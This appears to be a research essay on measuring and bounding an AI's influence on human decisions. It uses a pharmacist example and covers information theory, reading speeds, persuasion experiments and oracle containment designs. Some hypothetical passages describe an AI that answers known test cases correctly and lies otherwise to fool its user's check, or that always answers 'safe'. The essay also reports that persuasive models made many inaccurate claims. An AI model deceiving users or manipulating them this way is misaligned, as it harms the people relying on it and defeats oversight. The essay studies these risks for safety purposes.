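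The last row also undermines an earlier argument about confirmation. In 1991, Atmanspacher and Scheingraber suggested that pragmatic information tends to zero for complete confirmation and for complete novelty. Weinberger took complete confirmation to mean that the entropy of the messages tends to zero, so the ceiling seemed to prove the confirmation half of their conjecture. But an AI's answers can be completely predictable to an engineer who reads its log and still confirm nothing the pharmacist believes, because confirmation depends on her own expectations. In the revised theory, pragmatic information is zero exactly when no message changes her probabilities.

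In 2002 Weinberger could show only that pragmatic information stays below a fixed bound in the limit of complete novelty. He had a stronger result for a process that someone observes over time. If its successive states are independent and equally likely, as with tosses of a fair coin, seeing one doesn't help to predict the next.

### Mistakes and shifts in conduct

Weinberger interprets the baseline term as information that corrects the receiver's initial bias. This fits the pharmacist if the AI is as reliable as she thinks. She believed 1 pair in 16 was unsafe, but the AI receives mostly hard cases, and about 15 in 32 of them are unsafe. If she learned this and started each question with a 15/32 probability that the pair is unsafe, the baseline term would be zero and the average would drop to 0.83 bits, which is below the entropy.

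The interpretation fails if the answers are wrong. Suppose only 1 pair in 16 really is unsafe, and a fault replaces every answer with a coin toss. Her baseline is now correct and the answers mislead her, but the term is still 0.93 bits, because the formula uses her beliefs before and after the answers without accounting for whether those beliefs are correct.

Applying the decomposition to actions seems more useful for setting a limit on influence. If she again withholds the drugs with a probability equal to her belief, the numbers stay the same but their meaning changes. The mutual information of 0.83 bits measures how closely her decisions follow the AI's answers. The baseline term of 0.93 bits measures how far her overall rate of withholding has moved, from 6% of the pairs without the AI to 47% with it. If an AI always says "unsafe", the mutual information is zero but the baseline term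 is large.

Weinberger compares pragmatic information to free energy, the part of a physical system's energy that can do useful work. The comparison fits when the baseline is correct. Of the 0.35 bits of entropy in the answers the pharmacist expects, 0.31 are pragmatic information and 0.04 don't help determine whether the pair is unsafe. When the baseline is wrong, however, the pragmatic information can exceed the entropy. Weinberger replies that the receiver then gets two kinds of information, the messages and the update to her biases. This explains the excess but makes the comparison with free energy rather loose.

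### New options

Weinberger's formula requires every qᵢ to be greater than zero. Weinberger acknowledged in 2002 that messages in his theory can therefore change how likely existing possibilities are but can't add new ones.

This is a serious limitation for measuring an AI's influence, because people often ask an AI for ideas they haven't had. Suppose the AI tells the pharmacist that the patient can take both drugs if he leaves 12 hours between them. If she had never considered this option, her earlier probability of choosing it was zero, so the suggestion's pragmatic information is infinite, even if she now has only a 1% chance of following it.

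One remedy is to give every unconsidered option a small starting probability. If she becomes certain to follow the suggestion, a starting probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits and one in a million gives about 20. Her past conduct can't show which starting probability is right, since she has never taken the option. Another remedy is to combine options into broad groups such as "hand over both drugs" and "do anything else". The result is then finite, but a sensible new treatment plan and a dangerous one would count as the same action.

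### Stakes

Pragmatic information doesn't depend on what is at stake. If the pharmacist reads "unsafe" and her beliefs change as before, the answer has 3.42 bits whether the pair of drugs causes a rash or fatal bleeding.

The measure can't reflect the difference in severity between "rash" and "fatal bleeding", because relabelling the outcomes leaves the amount of information unchanged. Weinberger listed this among its properties in 2002. It is mathematically convenient, because nobody has to decide which outcomes matter.

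In the revised theory, Weinberger separates the amount of pragmatic information from its value, partly because there may be no consistent ranking of messages by value. A person might prefer a second message to a first and a third to the second, but not the third to the first. That is a fair objection to a general theory, but an operator who wants to limit the harm an AI does would still have to rank at least some outcomes.

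### The receiver's abilities

A message that the receiver can't process has zero pragmatic information, however long or complex it is. Weinberger thinks the receiver's computational capacity may play a role in his theory like that of channel capacity in Shannon's, but he leaves this to future research.

An answer's effect also depends on what the receiver already knows. "This drug interacts with warfarin" may have no effect on a pharmacist who thinks her patient doesn't take warfarin, but it could reverse the decision of a colleague who knows the patient does. In Weinberger's theory, an earlier message can therefore increase the average pragmatic information of a later one, whereas in Shannon's theory knowing one variable never increases the entropy of another on average. An inspector who measured each answer separately could miss the effect of two answers that change a decision only together.

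Weinberger's example of differences in ability comes from finance. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect all available information, so studying annual reports brings no advantage. He finds this hard to reconcile with the long success of investors such as Warren Buffett, and restates the hypothesis for individual investors. A market is efficient for an investor if none of the information available to him is pragmatically useful to him. The same reports may then be valuable to one investor and useless to another who can't keep up with them.

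An AI's answers can differ in the same way. If the AI gave the pharmacist 10,000 raw case reports, she would probably learn nothing from them before the patient had to leave. A colleague with a program that analyses such reports might learn within a minute that the pair is unsafe. A test that measured the answer's effect only on the pharmacist would give a figure close to zero.

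## How do communications engineers measure effect?

Engineers who build wireless networks and remote-control systems have practical reasons to measure what a message changes. Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, argues that channels now deliver bits so reliably that engineers can no longer ignore what the bits mean, especially when machines act on them. For example, a driverless car that uses video from a roadside camera to decide whether to brake doesn't need most of the pixels. Since many such devices share the same radio spectrum, a designer can serve more of them by sending only what each task needs.

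The survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts older designs, which aim to reproduce messages faithfully, with newer ones that rank information by its importance to the agents' shared objectives. Engineers often call this newer approach "semantic communication", even when they measure effects rather than meaning. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba concedes that linguists would call his subject pragmatics. He describes it as a way to get from Weaver's technical level to the effectiveness level while skipping the semantic level.

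### Task error

Shannon suggested a function that measures how undesirable it is to receive one message in place of another. Engineers now often base that function on the receiver's task. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) lists several such measures, including how badly a program classifies the data it receives.

For a decision, the natural choice is the loss from acting on the wrong message. Let U(x, a) be the utility of action a when x is true, which is a number for how good the result is, and let a(x) be the best action for x. If x is true and the receiver gets x̂, the task error is

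d(x, x̂) = U(x, a(x)) − U(x, a(x̂)).

Suppose that the pharmacist always follows the answer on her screen, and that withholding a safe pair counts as a task error of 1 and handing over an unsafe pair as 19. The AI is always right and answers "unsafe" half the time, but the line to the pharmacy sometimes swaps its two answers. One line swaps 1% of the answers of each kind. Another swaps 0.1% of the "unsafe" answers and 3% of the "safe" ones. The second line has the lower average task error, 0.02 per question compared with 0.10. An engineer who counted wrong symbols would still choose the first, because it swaps 1% of all answers and the second swaps 1.55%.

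### Age of incorrect information

Some tasks depend on how long the receiver has been wrong. An older metric, the age of information, measures how much time has passed since the latest update, so it grows even when nothing has changed. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposed multiplying two penalties instead:

age of incorrect information = f(t) × g(X, X̂).

Here g is a penalty for the mismatch between the true state X and the receiver's estimate X̂, and f grows with the time t since the estimate was last correct. An engineer can choose a g that is zero for small mismatches, or an f that rises steeply if the system is very vulnerable to wrong information.

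*Age of Incorrect Information in Random Access Channels without Feedback* (2023) uses a simple version of the measure, which is zero while the receiver's information is correct and otherwise equals the time since it became incorrect. Suppose the pharmacist's screen lists a patient's drugs and last received an update on day 0. The patient starts taking warfarin on day 3, and the next update arrives on day 8.

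| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Age of incorrect information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The update on day 8 lowers the second metric from 4 to zero whether the pharmacist can still prevent a dangerous combination or the patient never comes back.

### Value of information for a controller

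A controller is a device that keeps a system near a target, such as a thermostat. Soleymani, Baras and Hirche (2018), in *Value of Information in Feedback Control*, studied controllers that receive measurements from a sensor over a network. They defined the value of an observation as the change it makes to the "cost-to-go", the total cost that the system can expect from that moment on. If we also subtract the cost of sending it, the value is

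VoI = expected cost without the observation − expected cost with it − cost of sending it.

*Relation between Value and Age of Information in Feedback Control* (2024) shows that the best policy sends an observation only when this value is at least zero.

For example, a pharmacy has to keep its vaccine fridge at 5 °C, and the penalty over the next hour is the square of the deviation in degrees. The controller's estimate is 5 °C, and it can correct any deviation that a reading reveals. Sending a reading adds a penalty of 4. If the sensor measures 8 °C, the reading is worth 9 − 0 − 4 = 5, so the sensor should send it. If it measures 6 °C, the reading is worth 1 − 0 − 4 = −3, so the sensor shouldn't send it. The two readings are equally fresh but differ in value, so the age of information can't replace value as a measure. A controller programmed with the sensor's rule can also infer from silence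 that the fridge is within 2 degrees of the target.

### Grouping messages by the best action

In *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, Niu and Zhang (2026) try to unite these ideas in one theory of communication, control and decision-making. They credit Weinberger with an earlier formal definition of pragmatic information, but object that he proved no theorems about how to compress or transmit it.

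Niu and Zhang's theory groups possible messages twice. It first combines messages with the same meaning, much as Farquhar and colleagues do for semantic entropy. It then finds the action with the highest expected utility for each meaning and merges the meanings that share a best action. They call this second step the isoteleia mapping.

Suppose that the pharmacist's AI chooses among eight equally likely sentences, two for each of four meanings.

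| Meaning | First wording | Second wording | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | "They don't interact" | "There is no interaction" | Hand over |
| Harmless interaction | "They interact harmlessly" | "The interaction does no harm" | Hand over |
| Bleeding | "They can cause bleeding" | "Bleeding is a risk" | Withhold |
| Heart failure | "They can cause heart failure" | "Heart failure is a risk" | Withhold |

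Each sentence has a probability of 1/8, each meaning 1/4 and each best action 1/2. The entropy is therefore log₂ 8 = 3 bits for the sentences, log₂ 4 = 2 bits for the meanings and log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the actions. Niu and Zhang call the last figure the pragmatic entropy.

In general,

pragmatic entropy ≤ semantic entropy ≤ Shannon entropy,

because merging possibilities can never make an outcome harder to predict. The figures are equal when there is nothing to merge. The practical use is in compression: an engineer who only needs the pharmacist to take the best action can send one binary digit instead of three.

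All the messages grouped under one meaning must have the same best action, or the meaning has to be split. This rule is easy to break, and Niu and Zhang, who state it, break it in their first example, in which a car encounters a green light with probability 0.6, yellow with 0.3 and red with 0.1.

| Light | Utility of going | Utility of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | −5 |
| Yellow | −2 | 1 |
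| Red | −100 | 5 |

They group green and yellow as "proceed with caution", because going is better on average across the two, and calculate a pragmatic entropy of 0.47 bits. They conclude that the car doesn't need to tell green from yellow. But under their utilities, stopping is the better action at a yellow light. If yellow is grouped with red under "stop", the pragmatic entropy is 0.97 bits. A later example, in which a car must stop at both short and long red lights, does follow the rule.

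Niu and Zhang's suggested formula for task error has a similar problem. It takes the best utility available in the true situation and subtracts the best utility available in the situation the receiver believes it is in. With their grouping, the best expected utility is 5 for "stop" and 6 for "proceed", so mistaking a red light for "proceed" has an error of −1, as if the mistake were an improvement. The car loses 105 points, because it gets −100 instead of 5. They allow other non-negative measures of loss, and the formula for d above avoids the problem.

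A related paper, *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026), starts from the rules that a receiver, such as a car, follows. The "goal states" are the conditions that trigger these rules. The sender should transmit the least evidence that lets the receiver determine, as precisely as possible, which of these conditions hold.

### Can a channel carry more than its capacity?

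Niu and Zhang's order is reversed for channel capacity, where pragmatic capacity is at least as large as semantic capacity, which is at least as large as Shannon's. They explain that this breaks no physical limit, because the receiver no longer has to reconstruct every symbol, and a "pragmatic bit" may correspond to several ordinary ones.

This claim has a sensible version. A line that carries 3 bits per second can deliver either one of the eight sentences or three bare decisions every second. But three independent decisions, each between two equally likely actions, also amount to 3 bits, so the line still operates at Shannon's capacity, not above it.

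The pragmatic capacity exceeds Shannon's because of how Niu and Zhang define it. If X is the message sent and Y the message received, it is the largest possible value of

H(X) + H(Y) − Hₚ(X, Y).

The first two terms count individual messages, while the third counts only pairs of best actions. Suppose that a fault replaces each of the AI's sentences with one of the eight possible sentences at random. The sentences sent and received each have an entropy of 3 bits, and the four equally likely pairs of actions have an entropy of 2 bits. The formula gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 bits, although the line conveys nothing. Counting actions in all three terms correctly gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The pragmatic capacity therefore can't be the highest rate at which a channel reliably conveys actions, contrary to Niu and Zhang's interpretation.

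The error doesn't affect the ordering of entropies, which follows from the grouping alone. But it would matter for limiting an AI's influence through its channel, because the formula suggests that a receiver can learn more about what to do than the channel carries.

### Communication without a shared language

So far, the sender and receiver have agreed on what their signals stand for. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) drops this assumption. Sudan gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a city where she doesn't know the language. She doesn't have to learn what every word means, because the conversation succeeds if she reaches her destination.

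Their model has a user, a server that might help, and a referee who observes the environment and decides whether the user has achieved the goal. For example, when a computer has to print a page without knowing the printer's format, the computer is the user, the printer is the server, and the referee looks at the page. A server counts as helpful if at least one strategy would achieve the goal with it, but the user doesn't know which strategy.

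She also needs what Goldreich and colleagues call sensing, a yes-or-no test of her own progress. The test is safe if it eventually returns "no" whenever she is failing, and viable if some strategy keeps it at "yes". A test that always returns "no" meets only the first condition, and one that always returns "yes" meets only the second.

Goldreich and colleagues proved that a user with a suitable test can succeed with every server in a class, provided that for each server some successful strategy keeps the test positive. The user lists all possible strategies, tries the first, and moves to the next whenever the test turns negative. This can take a very long time, because some servers may ignore anyone who doesn't begin with a password, and a password of 20 binary digits would take up to about a million attempts. They also proved that no method can do much better for such a broad class of servers.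 They present their method to show that success is possible, and don't recommend building it.

According to Juba, sensing is both necessary and sufficient for tasks with a definite end. He also reports a theorem that any test safe with every helpful server is safe with all servers, even hostile ones. If a hostile server could fool the test, someone could build a server that behaves the same way except towards users with a certain password, whom it helps. This server would count as helpful but still fool the test for everyone else.

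The pharmacist could use such a test on an AI that answers only "0" or "1" without explaining which means "unsafe". She could ask about a few pairs she already knows and work out the code from the answers. Goldreich and colleagues likewise found that users can benefit from trying cases they don't need to solve, because a small case may expose a bad strategy with little effort. But her test isn't safe if the AI answers correctly about well-known pairs and lies about the others, because it would stay positive while her patients came to harm.

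In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2009) don't require the user and server to have the same goal, only compatible goals that they can verify. The referee decides whether the communication succeeds, so the theory doesn't measure how much effect any single message has.

### Applying these measures to an AI's answers

Engineers want as much useful effect as possible from each bit, whereas an influence bound is meant to cap the effect. Niu and Zhang state the engineers' aim explicitly: they subtract the cost of communication from its value and choose the rate that makes the difference largest. In the example with eight sentences, a good engineer would cut each answer from 3 bits to 1 without changing any of the pharmacist's decisions. A safety rule that shortened the AI's answers in the same way would not reduce the AI's influence on her decisions, and it would remove the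 words "bleeding" and "heart failure", which she could have used to check the answer.

These theories also need someone to state the goal. Niu and Zhang assume a known utility function and a receiver who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They mention conversations with language models as an application, but say that people's utilities in social and cognitive systems may be implicit, changing or contradictory, and leave such systems to future work. Even with a known utility function, the pharmacist may not choose the best action. If she reads "They interact harmlessly" and withholds the drugs because the word "interact" frightens her, their theory still groups that answer with the ones that lead her to hand the drugs over.

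Value of information compares the results of acting on a message with a baseline, the results of acting without it. It measures how much better off the receiver is, not how much her conduct changes. Under the 5% rule, the pharmacist withholds every pair without the AI, and with it she hands over the half that it calls "safe". Counting the withholding of a safe pair as a loss of 1, the AI's answers are worth 0.5 per question if it is as reliable as she thinks. If a fault replaces the answers with coin tosses, their value is −4.19, because about 15 pairs in 32 are unsafe. In both cases she departs from her baseline on half of the questions. An upper limit on value could therefore block the reliable AI and permit the faulty one.

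Pragmatic entropy doesn't involve a baseline. Suppose three pharmacists all follow the AI with the eight sentences, which recommends handing over half of the pairs. Without the AI, the first would consult a handbook and make the same decisions. The second would withhold every pair. The third would use a handbook with a printing error that reverses every entry. The AI changes none of the first pharmacist's decisions, half of the second's and all of the third's, but the pragmatic entropy is 1 bit for each of them.

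The grouping could still be useful for setting a limit on influence if it were based on the actions people take instead of the best ones. Two wordings that lead a reader to do the same thing would then count as the same answer, however many bits each takes.

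## Do human reading and decision speeds cap an answer's influence?

A person has to read an AI's answer before it can change anything else, and people process information slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion bits a second. By comparison, the New York Times (2024) put the download rate of a typical American home at about 262 million bits a second.

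Figures like these suggest that an AI that only answers questions can't have much influence. If a reader can take in and act on only ten bits a second, most of what a clever AI puts into its answers will be lost. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person taking in information at this rate day and night for 100 years would absorb less than 4 gigabytes. Such a limit would be useful for AI safety because nobody would have to enforce it.

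### How researchers measure the rate

To measure how much information a person's behaviour contains, a researcher has to decide which actions count as different. Zheng and Meister give the example of scratching a toe, where the entropy of the movement is larger if the researcher measures it in microns than in centimetres. A definite task determines which differences matter. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing another key is a different action, but pressing the same key slightly harder isn't. The information rate is then the entropy of the person's actions per second, minus the part unrelated to the task.

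A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text has an entropy of only about 1 bit per character because people can often guess the next letter, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Zheng and Meister made similar estimates for many other activities.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
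|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to a lecture | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
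| Reading English | 7–9 letters every 0.2–0.25 seconds, 1 bit each | 28–45 |

The lamp experiments are the classic measurements of decision speed. In 1952, William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, which psychologists now call Hick's law. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measuring the choices in bits, and found that reaction time rose linearly with the number of bits. At 5 bits a second, each doubling of the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second. These responses required no deliberation, so a pharmacist deciding whether to withhold two drugs will usually need far longer than Hick's law implies.

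Coupé and colleagues (2019), cited by Zheng and Meister, multiplied the speed of speech by the information per syllable in recordings of 17 languages. They got about 39 bits a second for each language, because speakers of faster languages convey less per syllable. This is three times the rate for listening to a lecture. Part of the difference comes from the assumed probabilities, since the 39-bit figure ignores much of the redundancy in language.

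The reading rate is also uncertain. Zheng and Meister derived it from how long the eye rests on one spot and how many letters it takes in. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give 238 words a minute as a typical speed for non-fiction. At five characters a word and 1 bit per character, that is only about 20 bits a second. Zheng and Meister say many of their numbers are rough and probably right to within a factor of two.

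### Objections to the 10-bit figure

In a published comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. In their view, controlling movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. When the pharmacist reaches for a box on a high shelf, for example, her brain continuously adjusts many muscles, and the 10-bit figure doesn't count this. The objection seems right, but it barely affects the argument about AI, which concerns reading and deciding. Xie and Alanwar use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

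A more relevant difficulty is that the rate depends on the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the task's outcome. If the pharmacist's task is to approve or reject pairs of drugs, her tone of voice counts as noise, even though it may determine whether a patient trusts her and takes his medicine. An AI that made her more abrupt with patients would influence her without raising her measured rate.

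Zheng and Meister conclude that unconscious learning adds very little to the total information a person absorbs. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at angles within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Even a kitten that learned the new range perfectly would have acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

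The kittens are also a good counterexample to the argument that few bits mean little influence. They took a long time to absorb the two bits, but those bits changed their brains.

### Three seconds and a billion options

At 10 bits a second, a person can take in 30 bits in three seconds, enough to pick one option out of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation for the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and another tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. If the guesser usually wins, the first player can apparently choose among about a million things within a few seconds. They use the game to show how slow thinking is, but hardly any practical decision has a million options. The pharmacist's decision has two options, so it takes at most one bit.

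An information rate limits how many distinctions a person can receive in a given time, but not what depends on each one. Suppose the head of a chain of 1,000 pharmacies reads "unsafe" and forbids every branch to dispense the two drugs together. Her decision is also a choice between two options, and it takes no more bits than the pharmacist's decision about one patient.

A few bits can also set off complex actions if another person or a machine supplies the details, much as one bit can stand for the whole Bible if the recipient already has a copy. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a short command such as "sip beer" if the robot can work out the movements. If an AI writes a program to reorganise the pharmacy's stock and the pharmacist approves it with one keystroke, thousands of operations may follow that she has never read about. The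 whole program can run even though her reading speed limits how much of it she understands.

The measured rate can be zero while an AI's influence is large. Zheng and Meister mention that a typist copying endless repeats of one letter can't convey much information, because the source has so little entropy. Similarly, if the pharmacist's AI answers "unsafe" for every pair of drugs, her decisions carry no information about the pairs, although she withholds nearly all of them. A cap on the rate, however low, would therefore not rule out a large influence.

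Each reader also has a separate capacity. If an AI tips one two-way decision a week for each of 100 million people, it uses about a tenth of a second of each person's capacity each week, at 10 bits a second. Together, those choices could still decide an election or make a product sell out.

### Detailed instructions and careful checks

Human reading and decision speeds do constrain an AI whose plans require people to carry out long, exact instructions. If a procedure involves 10,000 independent binary choices and a person has to make every one as the AI specifies, it takes at least 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) at 10 bits a second, and in practice probably much longer. The delay gives other people some time to notice what is happening, but it disappears if the person can paste the instructions into a machine.

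The same slowness makes an AI harder to check and correct. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human judgement as a channel that runs from people to an AI. A person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it as feedback, and the feedback can't carry more information than the narrower of these two stages allows. Suppose that there are M equally likely things the person might want and that their feedback carries C bits about which one it is. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, the AI will choose wrongly with a probability of at least

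1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the AI is wrong at least half the time. Cao concludes that collecting more feedback can't get past this limit while people's capacity and the complexity of what they want stay the same. But the proof covers only one piece of feedback per target. The conclusion is too strong if people can comment repeatedly on the same target, because the bits from each comment may then add up.

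Cao's limit helps explain why slow judgement may favour the AI, although it doesn't apply to how far the AI's answers move people. Suppose the pharmacist receives a 300-word explanation containing 12 claims, one of which is false. Accepting the advice takes one bit, but identifying the false claim takes log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. She can get those bits only by comparing the claims with other sources, and reading those sources adds to the 76 seconds she needs to read the explanation once at 238 words a minute.

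*Does AI Help or Harm?* found that an AI's advice can make people skip a valuable check. Slow reading makes every check take longer, so a pharmacist with a queue of patients may rely on an AI more than a faster reader would. The limit on how fast she can take in information could therefore increase the AI's influence instead of capping it.

Checking is even harder with speech than with text, where a reader can go back to a sentence that seemed doubtful. Xie and Alanwar describe Christiansen and Chater's theory that listeners have to condense language as it arrives because their memory of the exact words fades quickly.

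### Do answers with more information persuade more?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of information an AI provides affects its power to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, reports their three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which ranged from a small model that runs on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten messages with the model. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

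The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Providing many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and a method that begins by drawing out the participant's own views did worse than this basic instruction.

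Hackenburg and colleagues measured "information density" by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but it rests on few strategies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the randomised conditions.

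The AI's claims were less accurate when it was more persuasive. An automated check rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22 claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

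The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, a model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods most likely appear because models run out of accurate material, or become careless, when they try to produce many claims.

### A small choice of replies

In one part of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be, picked the best. This selection can make any reply at most 12 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence of the selected replies from the ordinary ones is at most log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits per turn. Over an average conversation of seven turns, that gives a limit of about 25 bits.

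With two open-source models, this small amount of selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. In a later experiment with some of the most advanced models of the time, a second model chose each reply from 20 candidates, which is at most 4.3 bits per turn, but the gain was only 0.8 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. If so, the effect depended more on which replies were available than on how many bits were used to choose between them.

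### Slowing the AI down

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems persuade people because they write so much so quickly. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, AI systems competed against human persuaders, including competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

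The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to about the debaters' length and speed. These systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its methods.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay | Approximate effect |
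|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 second | 14 points |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 seconds | 10 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 10 points |

This is reasonable evidence that restricting an AI's output can reduce its influence. But the limits cut the words in each reply by about four-fifths and the effect by only about 30%. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. At the 0.3 points per claim from the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by about 4. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different, but it suggests that each additional claim adds less to the effect.

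The participants' reading speed did not protect them from the unrestricted AI. At 238 words a minute, one of its replies takes 74 seconds to read, and all its replies in a typical conversation take about eight minutes. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which left enough time to read the AI's 37 claims but very little to check them, at one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have given participants less chance to think of objections.

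The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Across the kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is another reason for a measure of influence to include false claims.

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. They cite their earlier work, in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people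 to take political action, so the benefit of more information may depend on what the persuader wants people to do.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a decision may be irreversible by the time the influence behind it fades. If the pharmacist hands over a dangerous pair of drugs, changing her mind next month won't help the patient.

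### Claims and bits

Counting the claims in a conversation doesn't measure its information in bits. "Warfarin thins the blood" counts as one claim even for a pharmacist who has known it for years. Neither set of experiments recorded the probabilities needed to calculate surprisal or Bayesian surprise.

Because the researchers assigned conversations at random and included control groups, they can attribute the average change in opinions or donations to the AI. They can be less confident that the number of claims caused it, because an instruction to use more facts may also change a model's tone, and the limits in the 2026 study changed both the length and the delay of replies.

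Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that each claim may persuade people a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or that people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the second case, a single well-chosen claim would persuade as well as 37. In the third, participants might hardly need to understand the claims, and the amount of information they absorbed would be a poor guide to how much their opinions changed.

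The participants also differed from the pharmacist, who asks because she intends to act on the answer. They hadn't asked the AI what to think, and many disagreed with it at first, so it had to persuade them. Neither study tested how much one word can influence someone who already trusts its source.

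## What should a bound on an AI's influence measure?

People who want to limit an AI's influence have to impose the limit themselves, because human reading speed doesn't cap it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, the limit is the list of permitted answers. At its most extreme, the AI answers a single question with "yes" or "no". For a more general list, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They assume the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and eager to escape, so the design relies on the list being safe rather than on the AI meaning well.

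An earlier paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers an AI that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an AI would take considerably longer to manipulate anyone, but the risk grows with the number of questions and with the number of possible answers to each. A probability stated to three significant figures can take at least 900 values, which gives the AI about as much choice as six three-way answers.

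### What a short list guarantees

To see how much protection a list of N answers provides, compare the AI's choice with a random draw from the same list. Let E be any event, such as a patient's death, and let P(E|a) be its probability if the AI gives answer a. A random draw leads to E with probability

P_random(E) = (1/N) Σ P(E|a) ≥ (1/N) max P(E|a),

because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as its largest term. Multiplying by N gives

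max P(E|a) ≤ N × P_random(E).

The worst possible choice therefore makes any event at most N times as likely as a random permitted answer would. Suppose a list has 32 answers (5 bits) and a random one would lead to disaster one time in a million. Then the worst choice leads to disaster at most 32 times in a million. The argument holds even if the AI knows things nobody else does, because it applies separately to each way the world might be. The bound also doesn't depend on what the reader expects, unlike the ceiling that Weinberger had to withdraw.

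The guarantee is useful only if random answers are safe. Under the 5% rule, the pharmacist hands over no unsafe pairs without an AI. If the AI's answers were coin tosses, she would hand over half of the unsafe pairs. If a malicious AI always said "safe", she would hand over all of them. That is twice as many as with coin tosses, which is the most the guarantee for two answers permits.

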